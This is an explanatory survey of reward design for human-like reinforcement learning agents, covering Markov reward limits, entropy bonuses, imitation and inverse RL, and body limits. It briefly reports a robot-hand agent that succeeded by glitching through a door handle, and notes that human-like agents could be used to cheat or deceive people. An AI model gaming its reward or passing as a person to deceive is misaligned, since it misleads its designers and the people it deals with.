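# Specifying a reward for human-like behaviour without demonstrations

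## What counts as human-like, and what counts as doing without demonstrations

Human-like reinforcement learning aims to train artificial agents to do a task the way a person would. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. It has produced programs that defeat champion players and control robots, but they often behave in ways no person would. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions shaking, spinning and odd navigation among the habits researchers have noticed.

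The most direct way to make a program behave like a person is to train it on recordings of people doing the task, called demonstrations. These recordings do not always exist; for example, nobody has yet used an interface that is still a drawing. The alternative is to design the reward so that the behaviour that earns the most is also how a person would behave. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls giving an agent its reward function "reward specification", and warns that a bad specification leads to unexpected behaviour and slow learning.

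### An agent crossing a room

Suppose an agent, the learning system, controls a simulated human body standing five metres from a door. Several times a second, the agent receives the current state (where the body is, how fast it is moving, where the door is) and picks an action, such as a push from the left leg. The environment then gives the agent a reward, which is a single number for that step, calculated using a rule written by the designer called the reward function. A cost is a negative reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) defines a policy as a probability distribution over the possible actions in every state, so a policy may include chance. For example, the agent might go straight ahead nine times in ten and slightly to the left otherwise.

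One attempt, from the standing start to the door, makes an episode, after which the body goes back to its starting place. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and training means adjusting the policy to make its average return as high as possible. Later rewards often count for less. The usual formula, as in *Robot path planning using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

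where R₁ is the reward after the first action and γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1.

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) studied agents that steer a character to a target in a video game. Their two baseline agents have a typical reward. The agents lose 0.01 at every step and 1 for a fatal fall, and they gain 1 for reaching the target (a task bonus) and small amounts for getting closer to it (a guidance term).

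With only the step penalty and the task bonus, the reward favours crossing the room faster than a person would walk. Carlisle and Kuo (2023), in *Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking*, measured ten adults on short walks that began and ended at rest, and their fitted curve puts a five-metre walk at about 4.8 seconds. At five time steps a second, that is 24 steps, for a return of 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. An agent that hurls its body across the room in two seconds needs 10 steps and earns 0.90. Removing the step penalty still leaves the faster agent ahead if later rewards are discounted. At γ = 0.99, the task bonus alone is worth 0.79 to the walker and 0.91 to the faster agent.

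Carlisle and Kuo explain the human walking pace as a compromise between energy used and time taken. The reward in the example penalises time but not energy, so a human pace scores badly. Most other features of the movement don't affect the reward. The body can go forwards or backwards, with its arms swinging or clamped to its head, and the return is the same as long as the arrival time is the same. Which of these movements emerges then depends on chance during training. The range is very wide because people can perform a task with an infinite number of joint movements and muscle activations, as Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*.

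Experimental results are consistent with the arithmetic. Milani and colleagues compared three agents that all reached the target in about 60 steps, or 12 seconds. Judges watched pairs of videos, one of a person and one of an agent, and chose the more human-like. Their median accuracy was 83% against each of the two baseline agents and 50%, the same as guessing, against the third. The third agent had finer steering and extra penalties for sudden camera turns, wall collisions and dawdling.

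Guo and colleagues report a starker case, in which a simulated robot hand opened a door in 96% of attempts by pressing the handle with the back of the hand while pulling. One judge described it as "glitching its hand through the door handle". The agent's training data included human demonstrations, so demonstrations do not guarantee human-like movement when the training objective is success.

### Four meanings of "human-like"

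In the loosest sense, an agent is human-like if its outcomes resemble people's, meaning that it takes about as long, succeeds about as often and makes about as many errors. In the room, a body that glides sideways to the door with rigid arms at a constant 1.04 metres per second arrives after 4.8 seconds and meets this standard.

Walking in a straight line at constant speed does not match the manner of human walking, which covers path, posture and timing. In the study by Carlisle and Kuo, walkers sped up and slowed down in an inverted U, peaking at about 1.4 metres per second on a five-metre walk, and held a steady speed mainly on the longer walks. *Walking Paths to and from a Goal Differ* (Sreenivasa, Mombaur and Laumond, 2015) found that the path to a goal and the path back lay 0.5 to 1.9 metres apart, about 5% of the distance, because walkers anticipate the direction they will have to face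 on arrival.

An agent that completes a task can behave less like a human than one that fails at it. Guo and colleagues scored how similar agents were to human recordings, on a scale where 1 means as similar as the recordings are to each other and 0 means as similar as random movement. On hammering a nail, one of their agents succeeded every time but scored −0.03 for the sequence of states it passed through, while another scored 0.64 and never drove the nail in. The comparison uses little human data, with 25 recordings per task and a tenth of those used for testing.

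In a third sense, behaviour is human-like if its spread matches that of people. *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories*, a study of walking in virtual reality, puts the deviation from a person's own average path at about 10 to 15 centimetres in natural surroundings. People also differ from one another, and the ten walkers of Carlisle and Kuo took anywhere from 8.5 to 11.9 seconds to cover 12.7 metres. An agent that repeated the average human walk exactly would match people in outcome and manner but not in spread. Maximising return encourages this failure, because if a single path has the highest return, the best policy takes it every time.

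Adding random noise to the actions would not fix this, because human variation has structure. Dingwell, John and Cusumano (2010), in *Do Humans Optimally Exploit Redundancy to Control Step Variability in Walking?*, observed that minimising energy predicts how people walk on average but does not explain their variability. Their subjects, walking on a treadmill, corrected speed errors at the next stride but let stride length and stride time drift together for many strides, as long as speed stayed the same. Variation between people also has structure. In the study by Carlisle and Kuo, people who were slow over long distances were also slow over short ones. An agent that drew a new walking speed from the human range for every trip would reproduce the overall spread but resemble a different person each time.

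Under the last meaning, an agent is human-like if a human judge cannot tell its behaviour from a person's. Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, built a test of this kind for movement through a game world. Milani and colleagues found that some judges considered whether the character moved as a real person would, while others considered whether a person was at the controls. Brushing against a wall looks wrong on the first reading, but on the second it looks like a lapse in the player's attention. The researchers had asked about the real world, yet in a sample of 53 written explanations only 2 were clearly about real-world movement, 11 were about playing a game and 40 could have meant either.

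A judge's verdict also depends on how much behaviour the judge sees. The agent that repeats one average walk would probably convince a judge who watches a single clip, but the same judge would notice the repetition after watching ten. An agent might also match people closely on every measured quantity, yet a judge could still identify it from a detail that nobody thought to measure, such as a head that never turns.

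### How much human data

Human data can enter the work at several points, so "without demonstrations" is a matter of degree. The ladder below orders methods by how far human input reaches into training, not by the number of recordings.

1. No human data. The reward describes the task and nothing else, as for the baseline agents of Milani and colleagues.
2. Knowledge of human bodies and limits. The designer relies on general facts, such as how muscles pull on bones, how quickly people react, and that they avoid effort and pain.
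3. Averaged human records. The designer compares the agent's behaviour with an average of recorded human behaviour and adjusts the weights of the reward terms. The agent itself never trains on the recordings.
4. Human judgements of the agent's behaviour. People watch the agent and say what looks human and what does not, and their answers shape the reward.
5. Full demonstrations. The agent trains on recordings of people doing the task, by reproducing them (imitation learning) or by way of a reward function inferred from them (inverse reinforcement learning).

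"Without demonstrations" covers every rung of the ladder except the last. Each method below belongs on one of the rungs, and a result from one rung is weak evidence of what methods on another can achieve.

Selder and colleagues work on the second rung. They train simulated computer users whose bodies model human muscles and bones. The reward combines a task bonus, a guidance term and, where needed, a penalty on muscle activity, energy or a similar physical measure of effort. They say that most reinforcement learning on such body models uses no human reference data and depends entirely on the reward function.

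The clearest example of the third rung is *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations* (2023). Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues rewarded simulated bodies for walking at 1.2 metres per second and penalised them for muscle effort and for "pain", meaning overstretched joints and hard footfalls. They set the weights of four penalty terms by comparing the resulting gait with averaged measurements of human walkers. They stress that no human data entered the learning itself, and the claim is fair, because four numbers, identical for every joint and muscle and for four different body models, cannot store a recorded gait. With hundreds of weights, it would be much harder to distinguish tuning from copying.

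Besides setting the weights, the human data served to select and score the published gaits. These gaits are the most human-like from any point in training across ten runs. They were scored by the same measure that guided the tuning, which is the share of the walking cycle in which the simulated average stays within one standard deviation of the human data. That share was 73% for a body with 22 muscles and 43% for one with 80. Because these are best cases, a typical run would presumably do worse.

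Milani and colleagues' third agent is an informal example of the fourth rung. The researchers watched videos of the two baseline agents, picked out what looked wrong, and wrote a penalty for each fault. For future work, they suggest a more systematic version that would collect many people's preferences between pairs of clips and train on those.

Some researchers doubt that the lower rungs are enough. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that the designers of ALVINN, a 1988 self-driving system, had it mimic human drivers because human driving is hard to formalise as a reward. Guo and colleagues call demonstrations "both necessary and appropriate" when human-likeness is the goal, and they object that hand-written penalties take a great deal of work. In their own comparison, the one agent that learned without any human data scored −0.49 on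 average for its sequence of states, further from people than random movement. But that agent had only a task reward, so its failure is evidence about the first rung and doesn't show what body models, effort penalties or human judgements would have added.

### Who wants human-like agents

Game studios want characters that players find believable. According to Milani and colleagues, players enjoy human-like opponents more, and agents that had beaten world champions made poor partners in mixed teams with people. Studios could also use agents to test unfinished games. An agent used for testing should play like a person holding a controller, including the slips a person would make, and this matters more than whether its character walks realistically.

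Interface designers want simulated users who can test a keyboard or a virtual-reality menu before anyone recruits real ones. They care mostly about outcomes, such as completion times and error rates, and about how much users vary, though Selder and colleagues also ask that the movements be physically plausible. Biomechanics researchers study the manner of movement for its own sake. Schumacher and colleagues hope to learn how the nervous system coordinates far more muscles than a step requires. They also have a reason to avoid demonstrations, which they think often produce brittle policies that do not extend to new movements.

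Human-like behaviour meets a more practical need in vehicles and robots that operate among people. Milani and colleagues note that human drivers have to interpret and anticipate what an automated car will do, and Guo and colleagues expect robots with human-like movements to earn more trust and cause fewer accidents. The main link to AI safety is also the hope that familiar behaviour is easier to understand and predict. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that human-likeness can be misused, since an agent that passes for a person can cheat in competitive games or deceive the people it deals with.

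## What a reward can fix, and what demonstrations would add

A designed reward can produce human-like behaviour only if that behaviour earns the most under it. Such a reward exists for many human habits, but may not exist for habits that tie one choice to another or for variation that brings people no gain. Designers can deal with both problems by changing the state or the training objective. Demonstrations avoid these problems but have their own difficulties.

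### Habits that tie one choice to another

A Markov reward, the standard kind, depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey with one. Under one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the same return and every other policy earns less. They proved that for some sets no such reward exists.

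A mirror image of their main example shows why. Suppose an agent endlessly walks round a loop of corridor, passing two pillars, A and B, in turn. It can pass each pillar on the left or the right, and its choice doesn't affect which pillar comes next. The designer wants it always to pass on the same side and does not care which. If the state records only which pillar is ahead, there are four deterministic policies: left at both, right at both, left at A and right at B, and right at A and left at B.

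Let R(A, x) be the reward for passing pillar A on side x. An agent that starts at A, and picks side x at A and side y at B, has the return

G(x, y) = R(A, x) + γR(B, y) + γ²R(A, x) + … = [R(A, x) + γR(B, y)] / (1 − γ²)

One part of this depends only on the choice at A, and the other part only on the choice at B. The returns of the two consistent policies therefore add up to the same total as the returns of the two inconsistent ones:

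G(left, left) + G(right, right) = G(left, right) + G(right, left)

If both consistent policies are optimal with a return of 10 each, the two inconsistent policies must also total 20. Since neither can exceed 10, each has a return of exactly 10 and is also optimal. The same argument applies whatever numbers the designer chooses. Even if the two consistent policies can have different returns, they can't both beat the inconsistent ones, because their total would then be higher and the two totals must be equal. Abel and colleagues add that, in their version, changing the discount rate or the order of the states doesn't help either.

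The designer can still get an agent that always goes left by rewarding left, or one that always goes right by rewarding right. To allow either side but require consistency, the state must also record which side the agent took at the first pillar. The reward is then −1 for each later pass on the opposite side and 0 for every other pass. An agent that always goes left or always goes right earns 0, and one that switches earns less. This reward is still Markov because the state now includes the relevant history.

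*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly which sets of policies a Markov reward can make optimal. The designer permits one or more actions in each state, and the set contains every policy that uses only permitted actions. A reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal. Designers can use this result to check whether a Markov reward can express a habit before writing a term for it. It can express "Do not walk backwards when the door is ahead", because this rule forbids an action in a state. It can express "Keep to the side you chose" only if the state includes the choice, and "Walk at your usual speed" only if the state includes a usual speed.

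If an agent must remember ten earlier choices with two options each, it has up to 1,024 times as many states to learn about. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that a reward based on the whole history is reasonable to learn. A designer can limit the number of states by storing only what a particular habit needs. Skalse and Abate mention reward machines, which attach a small automaton to the reward function to keep track of the relevant events.

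Another way round the limit is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) showed that a reward with several components can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the corridor, one component could give 1 for going left at A and −1/γ for going left at B, and a second could give the same rewards with the signs reversed. If the designer accepts only policies that score at least 0 on both components, the two consistent policies pass and the two inconsistent ones fail. The guarantee does not extend to policies that use chance. An agent that tosses a coin at every pillar averages 0 on both components, so it passes despite behaving inconsistently.

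It is hard to say how often these limits matter in practice. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every environment, some sets had no matching reward, and such failures became more common as the policies in a set became less alike. But random sets are not human habits, so the exact share of failures is weak evidence of how often a reward would fail to capture the habits a designer wants. More usefully, they also give an algorithm that takes a small, fully described environment and a set of acceptable policies, and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

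Some of the failures are harmless. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a second kind of counterexample, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches. They earn the same return under any reward, but they also look the same to an observer.

Skalse and Abate found stricter limits when the reward has to rank all policies correctly, not just make the right ones optimal. They study the full ranking because training on a complex problem rarely finds the best policy. If a designer scores, say, speed and comfort separately, a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on those scores only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum. This excludes rules such as "be as comfortable as possible once you are fast enough". A cautious person may also prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. In general, no Markov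 reward can make an agent that maximises average return cautious about that return. A weighted sum of movement costs can therefore only approximate the behaviour of a person who thinks in thresholds or avoids risk.

### Variation

People's behaviour varies, but in a standard problem with finitely many states and actions, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. A policy that mixes two options earns an average of what they earn, which cannot exceed what the better option earns alone. If the options tie, mixing them is optimal, but so is always choosing one. Skalse and Abate use rock, paper, scissors to show that no Markov reward makes playing the three with equal probability the only optimal policy. If all three earn the same, an agent that always plays rock does just as well.

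The usual remedy is to add a bonus for unpredictability. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. The entropy of the policy in that state is

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

which is 0 when the action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. Instead of the average return, training then maximises the average of

Σₜ γᵗ [R(sₜ, aₜ) + αH(sₜ)]

where α, the temperature, sets how much the entropy is worth. Researchers call this the entropy-regularised objective. The bonus depends on the policy's probabilities as well as on the action taken, so it is not a Markov reward and the limit on chance does not apply to it.

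The policy that maximises this objective follows the softmax rule:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return, including future entropy bonuses, after taking action a in state s. Actions with a higher expected return are more likely, but every action has a nonzero probability.

Suppose an agent can walk to the door by two routes, with returns of 10 and 9, and the temperature is 1. If the agent takes the better route with probability p, the objective is 10p + 9(1 − p) + H. Always taking the better route gives 10, and choosing by a fair coin toss gives 9.5 + 0.69 = 10.19. The objective reaches its maximum of 10.31 when ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1, which gives p = 0.73. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent would take the better route more than 99.99% of the time, and at a temperature of 10, only 52% of the time.

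The designer must also set the temperature, and can estimate it from a record of human choices. If people split 60 to 40 between two routes whose returns differ by 1, the matching temperature is 1/ln(1.5), or about 2.5. The scale of the reward also matters under the softmax rule, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. In a standard problem, the same change leaves the best policy unchanged.

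Softmax choice makes a fresh draw at every step, which is a poor model of human variation. In the corridor, if both sides give the same reward, the agent passes each pillar on the left half the time, regardless of its earlier choices. It passes ten pillars in a row on the same side about once in 512 attempts. If the state also records the first choice, and each departure from it reduces the reward by 5, then at a temperature of 1 the agent still picks its first side at random but keeps to it at each later pillar with 99.3% probability. It then passes all ten pillars on the same side in 94% of attempts. Across many episodes, half the agents look like left-passers and half like right-passers, as people with different habits would.

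Designers can also produce differences between people by training several agents with different reward weights. For example, agents with different penalties for lost time would include slow and fast walkers, and each would stay slow or fast on every trip.

An entropy bonus does not make behaviour human, because it spreads behaviour around whatever the reward favours. If the reward favours inhuman movement, the agent will move in a variety of inhuman ways. Guo and colleagues found that an agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm built on this objective, was less human-like than random movement.

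### Three ways to learn from recordings

With demonstrations, the designer does not have to describe human behaviour in a formula. The simplest method is behavioural cloning. The designer splits each recording of a person into pairs of a state and the action the person took there, and trains a network to give the recorded actions a high probability. The agent then acts on the network's output. Training uses no reward, and the agent does not practise in the environment.

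The weakness is that small errors add up. After a slightly wrong action, the agent is in a state that no person in the recordings visited, where its next action is likely to be worse. If the agent has a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step, it gets through 200 steps only 13% of the time. When Guo and colleagues tested the cloned agent on four tasks with a simulated robot hand, it succeeded in 11% of attempts on average and never drove in the nail. They attribute this to training the agent to copy individual actions rather than to succeed at the task.

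Adversarial imitation lets the agent practise. It uses a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability D(s, a) that a state and action came from a person. Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and the designer records what it does.
2. The discriminator trains on a mixture of human and agent behaviour, labelled by origin.
3. The agent receives a reward that rises with D, such as −ln(1 − D), and updates its policy.

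Under that formula, an action the discriminator rates as 90% likely to be human receives a reward of 2.3, and one it rates at 10% receives 0.1. Because the agent receives rewards in states it reaches itself, it can learn to recover from its own mistakes. Ideally, the cycle ends when the discriminator can do no better than guess. At that point D is 0.5 everywhere and every action receives the same reward, so the final reward contains no information a designer could reuse in another task.

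Inverse reinforcement learning aims for a reusable reward. In the maximum-entropy version, the designer chooses measurable features of behaviour, such as time taken or number of turns, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The method also assumes that people follow a softmax rule over whole paths, so a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its return. It starts with a guess at the weights, computes the average features of the behaviour those weights predict, and compares them with the human averages. It then lowers a feature's weight if people show less of it than predicted, raises the weight if they show more, and repeats the process until the averages match.

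Suppose that one route takes 5 minutes and another takes 6, and that people choose the shorter one 73% of the time, for an average of 5.27 minutes. With a starting weight of 0 per minute, the model predicts an even split and an average of 5.5 minutes. People take less time than that, so the method lowers the weight. At −1 per minute, the model predicts a split of 73 to 27, the averages agree, and the method stops. Lee and Popović, in *Learning Behavior Styles with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a similar real case, in which the maximum-entropy method predicted route preferences from taxi drivers' GPS records.

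### Why behaviour does not reveal the reward

A recovered reward may reproduce the recorded behaviour and still be the wrong one. Ng and Russell (2000), who gave the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

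Extra assumptions rule out some of the candidate rewards. Abel and colleagues encountered the all-zero reward in their own algorithm and excluded it by requiring better policies to beat worse ones by a minimum margin. In the route example, the softmax assumption excludes it because zero reward predicts an even split, and people did not split evenly. But other rewards still fit, since a weight of −2 per minute at a temperature of 2 gives the same 73%, as does adding the same amount to the reward for both routes.

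The more serious ambiguity concerns what the features mean. Someone who always passes a pillar on the left may like the left side, or may like being near the window, which is also on the left. A reward for either preference fits every recording made in that corridor. In a corridor with the window on the right, the two rewards favour different sides, and the original recordings don't show which is correct.

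Any method of this kind also needs a model of how a person turns a reward into behaviour, including the mistakes they make. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that, in general, nobody can infer both the reward and the model of errors from behaviour alone, and that a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem. The 27% of trips by the longer route might be the slips of a person who only wants to save time, or the deliberate choices of a person who sometimes prefers the view. The behaviour would even fit a person who wants to waste time and usually fails. All three explanations predict the same trips, so recording more trips would not separate them.

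Schwarzer and colleagues cite later theoretical work which found that a wrong model of errors almost always leads to a wrong reward. In problems with continuous actions, such as movement, a very small error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred weights.

Their own solution is to collect behaviour on tasks where the reward is known. One network condenses a set of a person's trajectories into a short numerical description of the task, and another uses that description to predict the reward in any state. Training compares these predictions with the known rewards. The combined system can then estimate the reward for an unfamiliar task from people's behaviour on it, without an explicit model of how people go wrong. It scored close to the maximum on an existing benchmark of suboptimal behaviour. However, people on the new task have to behave in the same way as those in the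 training data, and the designer needs more human data than before, with rewards attached.

These problems matter less for imitating people than for working out what people want. An assistant that mistakes a slip for a preference will pursue the wrong goal. But if an agent only has to look human, its designer does not need to know why the person took the longer route, as long as the agent takes it about as often. A wrong explanation does harm when the designer moves the reward to a new setting, where the possible explanations no longer predict the same behaviour.

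### What demonstrations now buy

Recent work combines demonstrations with a task reward to get both human-like movement and task success. Macro Action Quantization (MAQ), a method by Guo and colleagues, restricts the agent to movements like those in the demonstrations. It first cuts the demonstrations into overlapping sequences of up to nine actions, called macro actions. An encoder network turns each macro action and its starting state into a list of numbers, which MAQ replaces with the nearest entry in a small codebook. A decoder network learns to rebuild the macro action from that entry and the starting state.

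The agent then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, except that it chooses a codebook entry instead of choosing actions directly. The decoder turns the entry into a sequence of actions suited to the current state, and the hand carries out the whole sequence before the agent chooses again. The reward covers only the task, and human-likeness comes entirely from the limited set of movements available to the agent. MAQ therefore does not show which reward terms would produce the same behaviour.

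Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) added a second codebook in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*. Their method, HiMAQ, matches each encoded sequence to one of up to 64 fine entries, then that entry to one of up to 16 coarse ones. The agent picks a fine entry, but the decoder receives only the corresponding coarse entry, so the agent still has at most 16 available movements in any state. With the codebooks held fixed, agents that picked fine entries succeeded in 61% of attempts, against 51% for agents that picked coarse entries directly. The gain must come from easier training, because the available movements were the same.

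Both teams used the same recordings of four tasks (opening a door, hammering a nail, turning a pen and moving a ball) and combined their methods with three learning algorithms. SAC learns by trial and error alone, while IQL and RLPD also train on the recordings directly. The table gives averages over the four tasks. Similarity is measured on the sequence of states, where 1 is human and 0 is random movement. For the last column, Luqman and colleagues showed 22 judges a clip of a person beside a clip of an agent and asked them to pick the person. A perfect imitation would fool the judges half the time.

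| Agent | Similarity | Success | Judges fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.16 | 11% | 24% |
| SAC | −0.49 | 19% | 18% |
| SAC with MAQ | 0.56 | 28% | 33% |
| SAC with HiMAQ | 0.63 | 32% | 34% |
| IQL | 0.21 | 14% | 13% |
| IQL with MAQ | 0.63 | 39% | 32% |
| IQL with HiMAQ | 0.67 | 68% | 38% |
| RLPD | 0.10 | 68% | 25% |
| RLPD with MAQ | 0.56 | 52% | 37% |
| RLPD with HiMAQ | 0.62 | 61% | 43% |

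In the table, RLPD and IQL scored about three to six times higher on similarity when MAQ restricted the menu. In the earlier study by Guo and colleagues, with 19 judges, MAQ raised the share of judgements in which RLPD passed for a person from 24% to 39%. The length of the macro actions mattered more for success than for similarity. With macro actions only one action long, RLPD with MAQ already had a similarity of 0.46 but succeeded in only 25% of attempts.

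The advantage of HiMAQ over MAQ is less certain. Similarity improved by 0.04 to 0.07, but repeated training runs on a task typically differed by about 0.1. If the trials were evenly spread, each agent appeared in roughly 53 comparisons, too few to distinguish 43% from 37%. Most of IQL's gain in success comes from the hammering task, where it went from 0% to 87%. That result depends on the ratio of fine to coarse entries, since the smallest ratio gave 27%, and the researchers chose the ratio by comparing results on the same four tasks.

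Judges also compared agents with one another, and the results of the two studies seem to conflict. RLPD with MAQ won 71% of its comparisons in the study by Guo and colleagues, close to the 74% for human recordings, but only 48% in the later study, where people won 71%. This is probably because the first study included the plain algorithms, which are easy to beat, while the second included only people and agents with MAQ or HiMAQ. RLPD with HiMAQ did best among the agents in the second study, winning 54%. The clips also show the agents in favourable cases, because Luqman and colleagues took them from each agent's best five out of 25, ranked by success and human-likeness.

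Demonstrations also have drawbacks. Plain RLPD succeeded more often than RLPD with either menu because it could use movements that no person had made. The recordings also set an upper limit on quality. People made them by controlling the simulated hand remotely, which added some jerkiness, and one judge mistook a genuine recording for a machine's because the hand overshot its target and corrected itself twice. An agent that faithfully copies such recordings resembles a person operating a robot hand, which may not be what the designer wants.

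None of this shows that a written reward could not do as well, since the comparison included no agent with carefully designed movement costs.

### Borrowing a cost from other people's data

A designer without demonstrations of the task can still use a cost function that researchers have inferred from recordings of something else. The new agent trains on the cost function and never on the recordings, so for the new task this counts as working without demonstrations, at the same level as using general knowledge of human bodies and limits.

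In 2010, Lee and Popović showed how this works for animated characters. Their characters move by joining short clips of recorded human motion, and the agent chooses which clip comes next. To set the style of movement, an animator acts out a few examples, and the method searches for feature weights that make similar behaviour optimal.

The method adds up each feature over a path, counting later steps less. The sums for the animator's examples are the target. The method proposes a set of weights, computes the best policy for them, adds up that policy's features, and uses the distance to the target to propose better weights. It builds on an earlier algorithm that could return a random mixture of policies that matched the target only on average. The newer method instead searches for the single policy closest to the examples, because randomly choosing between standing still and running does not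 amount to walking. It found satisfactory weights within 200 rounds and half a day of computing.

Finding such weights by hand is hard. In their illustration with two features, fewer than 2% of the possible weightings gave satisfactory behaviour, and they expect the share to shrink sharply as features are added. A small change in one weight could also change the behaviour drastically. These are good reasons to start from a cost that somebody else has already fitted.

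To reuse a style, Lee and Popović kept the weights, changed the surroundings and replaced the goal. They transferred normal, watchful and playful ways of avoiding obstacles to places not in the examples, and blended styles to produce intermediate ones. When a character behaved badly in a new place, the animator added a corrected example for that situation and the method refitted the weights. The characters' limb movements looked human because they came from clips of people. The reward transferred only the choice of path and gait, so the results are weak evidence about whether a reused reward can make a body move naturally without such clips.

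Research on arm movement comes closer to that question. Berret and colleagues (2011) asked people to reach for a bar without telling them where to touch it, then searched for the costs under which the average recorded movement would be optimal. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which control engineers call inverse optimal control. A combination of an energy cost and a smoothness cost fitted better than either one alone. Anyone building a simulated arm can use that combination without recording any reaches themselves.

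A borrowed cost function may not work in its new setting. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits all of them. Inferred rewards are also ambiguous, so a cost function that fits one task for the wrong reason can fail on the next.

### Choosing between them

The choice depends mainly on which recordings exist. If there are recordings of people doing this task with the same body and controls as the agent, imitation is the best-supported option. It works better combined with a task reward, as in MAQ, than as plain cloning. About two dozen recordings per task were enough for the robot hand. Another approach is better if the recordings are poor, if the agent must handle situations far from those recorded, or if it must succeed in ways that people do not.

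If recordings exist only for related tasks, the designer can reuse a cost estimated from them, provided that its features mean the same thing in the new task. An energy cost for an arm applies to any reach, but an apparent preference for the left side may actually depend on where a window is. Testing the cost in a setting where the rival explanations predict different behaviour will show whether it carries over, and requires only a few human observations.

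If there is no existing cost to borrow, the designer has to write the reward. They should check each desired habit against the test of permitted actions, and add memory to the state for any habit that fails. Where people vary, the designer can add an entropy bonus or train several agents with different weights. A borrowed cost can also serve as one term in a written reward, and people's comparisons of the agent's behaviour can help fill in what the designer cannot write as a formula.

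## Giving the agent human limits

Much human-like behaviour is a sensible response to human limits. People wait for a large gap in traffic because they can't judge a car's speed exactly, and they slow down near a small button because their hands are imprecise. An agent with perfect sight and an exact arm has no reason to do either. The first design step is therefore to put these limits into the agent and its simulated world, before writing any reward term for human-likeness.

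A penalty is weaker than a limit because the agent will accept a penalty if the task bonus is large enough, but it cannot exceed a limit. A penalty also tends to target one habit, while a limit affects behaviour in every situation. Selder and colleagues warn that adding a penalty for each unwanted behaviour tends to produce an overly complex reward that suits only the case at hand.

The limits have to be in place during training. If a designer adds a delay to an agent after training, the agent acts too late. An agent that trains with the delay can learn to start early or leave a safety margin, as people do.

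### Senses, memory and speed of action

Noise, meaning random disturbance of signals, affects everything the nervous system does, according to Faisal, Selen and Wolpert in *Noise in the nervous system*. The simplest way to make an agent's perception noisy is to add a random number to each measurement before the agent receives it. The agent then has an observation instead of the true state, so its task becomes a partially observable Markov decision process.

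To simulate a reaction delay, the designer stores recent observations and gives the agent an old one. At ten steps a second, a delay of 0.3 seconds means showing the agent the world as it was three steps ago. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about four metres in that time. The agent should also receive its own actions from those three steps, or it can't work out where its body is now.

The designer can limit the agent's field of view by showing it only what lies in front of its head, or by blurring everything except a small area around its point of gaze. Moving the head or the gaze then becomes one of the agent's actions. An agent with a narrow view must turn its head to check for cars before crossing a road, which an agent with all-round vision has no reason to do.

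Memory limits matter partly because an agent can use memory to average out noise. If the errors in successive glances are independent, averaging 100 glances makes the error ten times smaller. An agent with noisy eyes and a perfect memory can therefore stand still for ten seconds and get an almost exact view of its surroundings. The designer can prevent this by giving the agent only its last few observations, or by making stored ones fade.

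A cap on action rate matters most in games. *Towards Human-Like RL* (Ho, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) reports that without a cap, AlphaStar, an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, sometimes peaked at 900 or even 1,500 actions a minute, while people manage 600 at most. Its developers then limited the rate. The cap should apply over short periods, because an agent allowed 600 actions in any minute could use 100 of them in a single second.

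A muscle-driven body also limits the agent, because muscle force takes time to build up after a command. *Reinforcement Learning Control of a Biomechanical Model of the Upper Extremity* (Fischer, Bachinski and colleagues, 2020) approximates this delay with two time constants, of 30 and 40 milliseconds. After a sudden full command, the turning force at a joint reaches about 42% of its final value in 50 milliseconds and 78% in 100. If the agent reverses its command every 10 milliseconds, the force peaks at about 5% of the maximum and then settles into swings of about 1%. A body like this can't shake rapidly, so the designer doesn't need to penalise shaking.

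### Why a small target takes longer

The best-studied limit is noise that grows with the control signal. The stronger the command to a muscle, the larger the random error in the force it produces.

Suppose a hand with a mass of 1 kilogram has to move 30 centimetres, pushing forwards for the first half of the movement and braking for the second. To cover a distance D in time T, it needs a force of 4D/T², which is 3.3 newtons if the movement takes 0.6 seconds and 13.3 newtons if it takes 0.3 seconds. If the force has a new random error every 10 milliseconds, with a typical size of 10% of the force, the hand typically misses by 0.9 centimetres in the slow movement and 1.3 centimetres in the fast one.

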